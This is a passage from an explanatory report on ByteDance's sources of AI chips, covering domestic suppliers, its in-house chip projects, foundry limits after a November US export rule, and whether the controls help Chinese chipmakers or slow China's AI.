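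These figures also suggest that ByteDance bought far fewer Chinese chips in 2025 than it had reportedly planned, unless suppliers other than Huawei and Cambricon sold it a great deal. The Financial Times' January 2025 report implied that ByteDance would spend about 24 billion yuan with Chinese suppliers such as these two. But it bought almost nothing from Huawei that year, and Cambricon's revenue from all its customers was only about a quarter of that sum. ByteDance's planned purchases from Huawei in 2026 may also fall short.

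In June 2026 ByteDance was also considering smaller chipmakers. Liu (2026) reported that ByteDance had bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, at a favourable price. On the same day, Lv and Chen (2026) reported that the two companies were still negotiating a purchase of 50,000 chips. The reports may concern the same deal at different stages, or ByteDance may have been negotiating a second purchase. Analysts also named Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame as possible suppliers.

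According to Lv and Chen, ByteDance uses different suppliers for training and inference. They say it uses Huawei's Ascend chips mainly to train models in large clusters and Cambricon's for some of the more demanding inference, and would use Iluvatar's Zhikai chips for large volumes of ordinary requests. Huawei's Ascend 950PR is designed for inference, but ByteDance may use other chips in the Ascend family for training.

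Li Yuxuan, who heads AI infrastructure technology at the Chinese AI company ModelBest, said Chinese chips were already good enough to use for inference. Inference makes up most of the demand for computing and places fewer demands on memory, software and the links between chips. A buyer with several suppliers can also negotiate lower prices and is less exposed if one of them can't deliver, but its engineers have to do extra software work.

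Besides using Chinese chips for inference, ByteDance has finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on them, according to Yicai's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips*, published on 7 December 2026. ByteDance said the experience would prepare it for larger-scale training on the next generation of Chinese processors. That suggests it doesn't consider current Chinese chips a full replacement for Nvidia's for training its largest models.

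### ByteDance's own chip

ByteDance began hiring many chip staff in 2022. According to The American Bazaar's summary of the South China Morning Post report, its design unit had about 1,000 people by the end of 2025 and had made progress towards the tape-out of a processor that matched the H20 at a lower cost. Tape-out is when designers send a finished design to a factory. ByteDance was also investing in companies that develop high-bandwidth memory, which an accelerator needs.

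ByteDance has no chip factory, so it needs a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. In 2024 it was working with the American designer Broadcom on an advanced AI processor for TSMC to make. By February 2026 it was negotiating with Samsung over an inference chip codenamed SeedChip, Mo and colleagues reported. The talks also covered access to Samsung's memory chips, which were extremely scarce.

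ByteDance expected samples by the end of March and planned to make at least 100,000 chips in 2026, then gradually raise production to as many as 350,000. A spokesperson called the information about the project inaccurate but did not correct it. ByteDance had responded similarly to earlier reports about its spending.

If SeedChip is the processor that matches the H20, 100,000 of them would have the arithmetic speed of only about 15,000 H200s but the memory bandwidth of about 83,000, slightly more H200s than ByteDance's US licence allowed. They could therefore take over a large amount of inference and free Nvidia chips for training. With 350,000 SeedChips, ByteDance would have the arithmetic speed of about 52,000 H200s and the bandwidth of 290,000. These comparisons assume that ByteDance matched the H20's memory as well as its arithmetic speed, which is difficult when fast memory is scarce.

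Whether ByteDance reached 100,000 chips in 2026 is unknown. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company has never publicly disclosed its progress in chip design. The June article also describes a separate project for a CPU, the ordinary processor in a server. ByteDance had used an early version since late 2025 and aimed to mass-produce a new one in the second half of 2027. A CPU can't replace an accelerator, but AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need more CPU computing than simple chatbots do.

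ByteDance has also sought help from other chip designers. It was working with the American company Qualcomm to develop the CPU faster and secure foundry capacity. Qualcomm was also in talks to design custom AI chips for ByteDance, according to *Qualcomm in talks to design custom chips for ByteDance* (Constantin, 2026). In October, ByteDance was in advanced talks to buy custom data-centre chips from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, according to *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (TechNode, 2026), which cited Bloomberg. ByteDance may have wanted several sources in case one failed, or its own team may have been unable to deliver enough chips soon enough.

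Shi Yunfeng, who led ByteDance's AI chip group, then resigned and was handing over his work by mid-November, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). His departure does not show that the project was in trouble, but it came when ByteDance needed its own chips more than ever.

Even with a finished design, a company needs scarce parts to make chips. In September, Chinese chip companies were competing for packaging substrates, the small layered boards that connect a chip to the circuit board below it. *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage* (Wang, 2026) reported that ByteDance was preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on substrates by 2030. That would equal the original plan for Nvidia chips, so the figure seems too high for one component unless it includes other parts or finished chips.

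### How much of the Nvidia plan these chips could replace

The table below gives the reported amount for each substitute and, where possible, its approximate value. Because the original plan was 100 billion yuan, each value in billions of yuan is also a percentage of that plan. The RTX PRO 5500 row assumes that ByteDance ordered a third of the three companies' cards and receives 5% to 10% of its order. The Cambricon value is the estimate based on the company's average revenue per chip.

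| Substitute | Amount for ByteDance | Status | Value (billion yuan) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend | Not given | Plan for 2026 | more than 40 | TechNode |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 200,000 chips | Pre-order | about 11 | Tom's Hardware |
| Iluvatar | 50,000 chips | In talks, June 2026 | not known | Lv and Chen |
| ByteDance's own chip | at least 100,000 chips | Production plan for 2026 | not known | Mo and colleagues |
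| RTX PRO 5500 | 50,000 to 100,000 cards | Possible deliveries, mostly from 2027 | 4 to 8 | Reuters |

If Huawei and Cambricon delivered everything in the table, ByteDance would spend about half as much on their chips as it had planned to spend on Nvidia's. Most of that would go to Huawei, and the Huawei figure is also the least consistent with what is known about budgets and production.

### Moving the 2027 budgets

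On 2 December 2026 AsiaOne published a Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. The immediate reason was the November US rule, which threatened the computing power they rented abroad. ByteDance planned to spend more on its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

Only Tencent's plans included figures. It had intended to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and was considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware. ByteDance's shift was described as "similar", but neither its original budget nor the amount it might move is known. The companies were still waiting to see how strictly the US would enforce the rule, so these plans could change again.

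Chinese suppliers may not be able to fill the new orders. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has faced limits on expanding its output, and Chinese companies don't have enough of the factories and equipment needed to make advanced chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said in September that the company was restricting sales abroad because it was struggling to meet demand for AI chips in China. If supply can't grow, extra spending by ByteDance will mostly raise prices or take chips from other Chinese buyers.

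The November rule also made foreign factories harder to use. Some Chinese designers could previously have advanced chips made abroad without an individual US export licence. One fast track relied on approved packaging companies, which finish and test the chips. The US cut it back sharply to stop Chinese companies from ordering through shell companies in other countries, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (이, 2026). TSMC then suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre production, AsiaOne reported. TSMC has offered its 28-nanometre process since about 2011, and a modern accelerator made with it would be far too slow and use too much power to compete.

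ByteDance is more exposed to this change than a buyer that relies only on finished chips, because it meant to have Samsung or TSMC make its own chip designs, and the rule's tougher restrictions cover Samsung too. Moving an existing design to SMIC would take months of engineering, since each foundry has its own manufacturing process. ByteDance would then compete with other Chinese companies for SMIC's limited capacity. Industry insiders quoted in Yicai's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* thought the restrictions could disrupt chip supplies in the short term, depending on how the rule was enforced and how much Chinese factories could produce.

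### Do the controls help China's chipmakers or slow its AI?

People who think the controls speed up China's chip industry can point to ByteDance's spending. Huawei had trouble selling its chips to large private companies until Nvidia's became hard to get. Cambricon made its first annual profit in 2025, when ByteDance was reportedly its main customer. Sales to such buyers fund new designs, and the buyers' engineers find faults that a chipmaker might miss in its own tests.

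Chinese companies have also shown that they can train sizeable models without Nvidia. China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips, and the delivery company Meituan used 50,000 Chinese accelerators to train its LongCat 2.0, according to 정's *美 반도체 규제 맞선 中⋯자국산 칩으로 AI 개발 가속* (2026). Software is improving too, and DeepSeek rewrote part of its code for Huawei's Ascend 950 chips and reached up to 98.5% of the hardware's theoretical maximum speed in one operation, according to Yicai. A whole model would run less efficiently than this one carefully optimised operation.

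Several Chinese companies, however, have said the controls slow China's AI development. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November that the new US rule "sets everyone back in China". Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that without overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, AsiaOne reported. The founder of MiniMax, another AI start-up, called the lack of computing power the biggest constraint on developing its M4 model.

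Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) shows that executives made similar complaints well before the November rule. They have an interest in blaming slow progress on a shortage, and Moonshot's warning is a forecast. But three of Reuters' sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, and one expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. These companies would have less reason to hold back spending if Chinese chips could easily replace Nvidia's.

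The leaders of Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, admit that they are still far behind OpenAI and Anthropic. They attribute this to the American companies' lead in research expertise, engineering and resources, so chips are only part of the explanation. Seed has also refused to train its models on the outputs of stronger ones. Doing so could narrow the gap quickly, but Seed thinks it would weaken its research in the long run.

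For 2027, the case that the controls will slow AI development is stronger. Huawei already can't meet demand, and new factories take years to build, but ByteDance needs computing power now. The benefits to Chinese chipmakers are likely to last longer, though these companies still have to catch up with Nvidia as it improves its own chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei plans more powerful chips and much larger connected systems, while Nvidia advertises 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt from Rubin as from Blackwell.

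US controls only partly explain the growth of Chinese chipmakers. In 2026 Beijing kept ByteDance from importing most of the H200s that Washington had licensed, so ByteDance shifted some of its demand to Huawei and Cambricon. The November rule adds to that demand, but it also restricts access to TSMC and Samsung, which makes it harder for Chinese designers, including ByteDance, to supply the chips.
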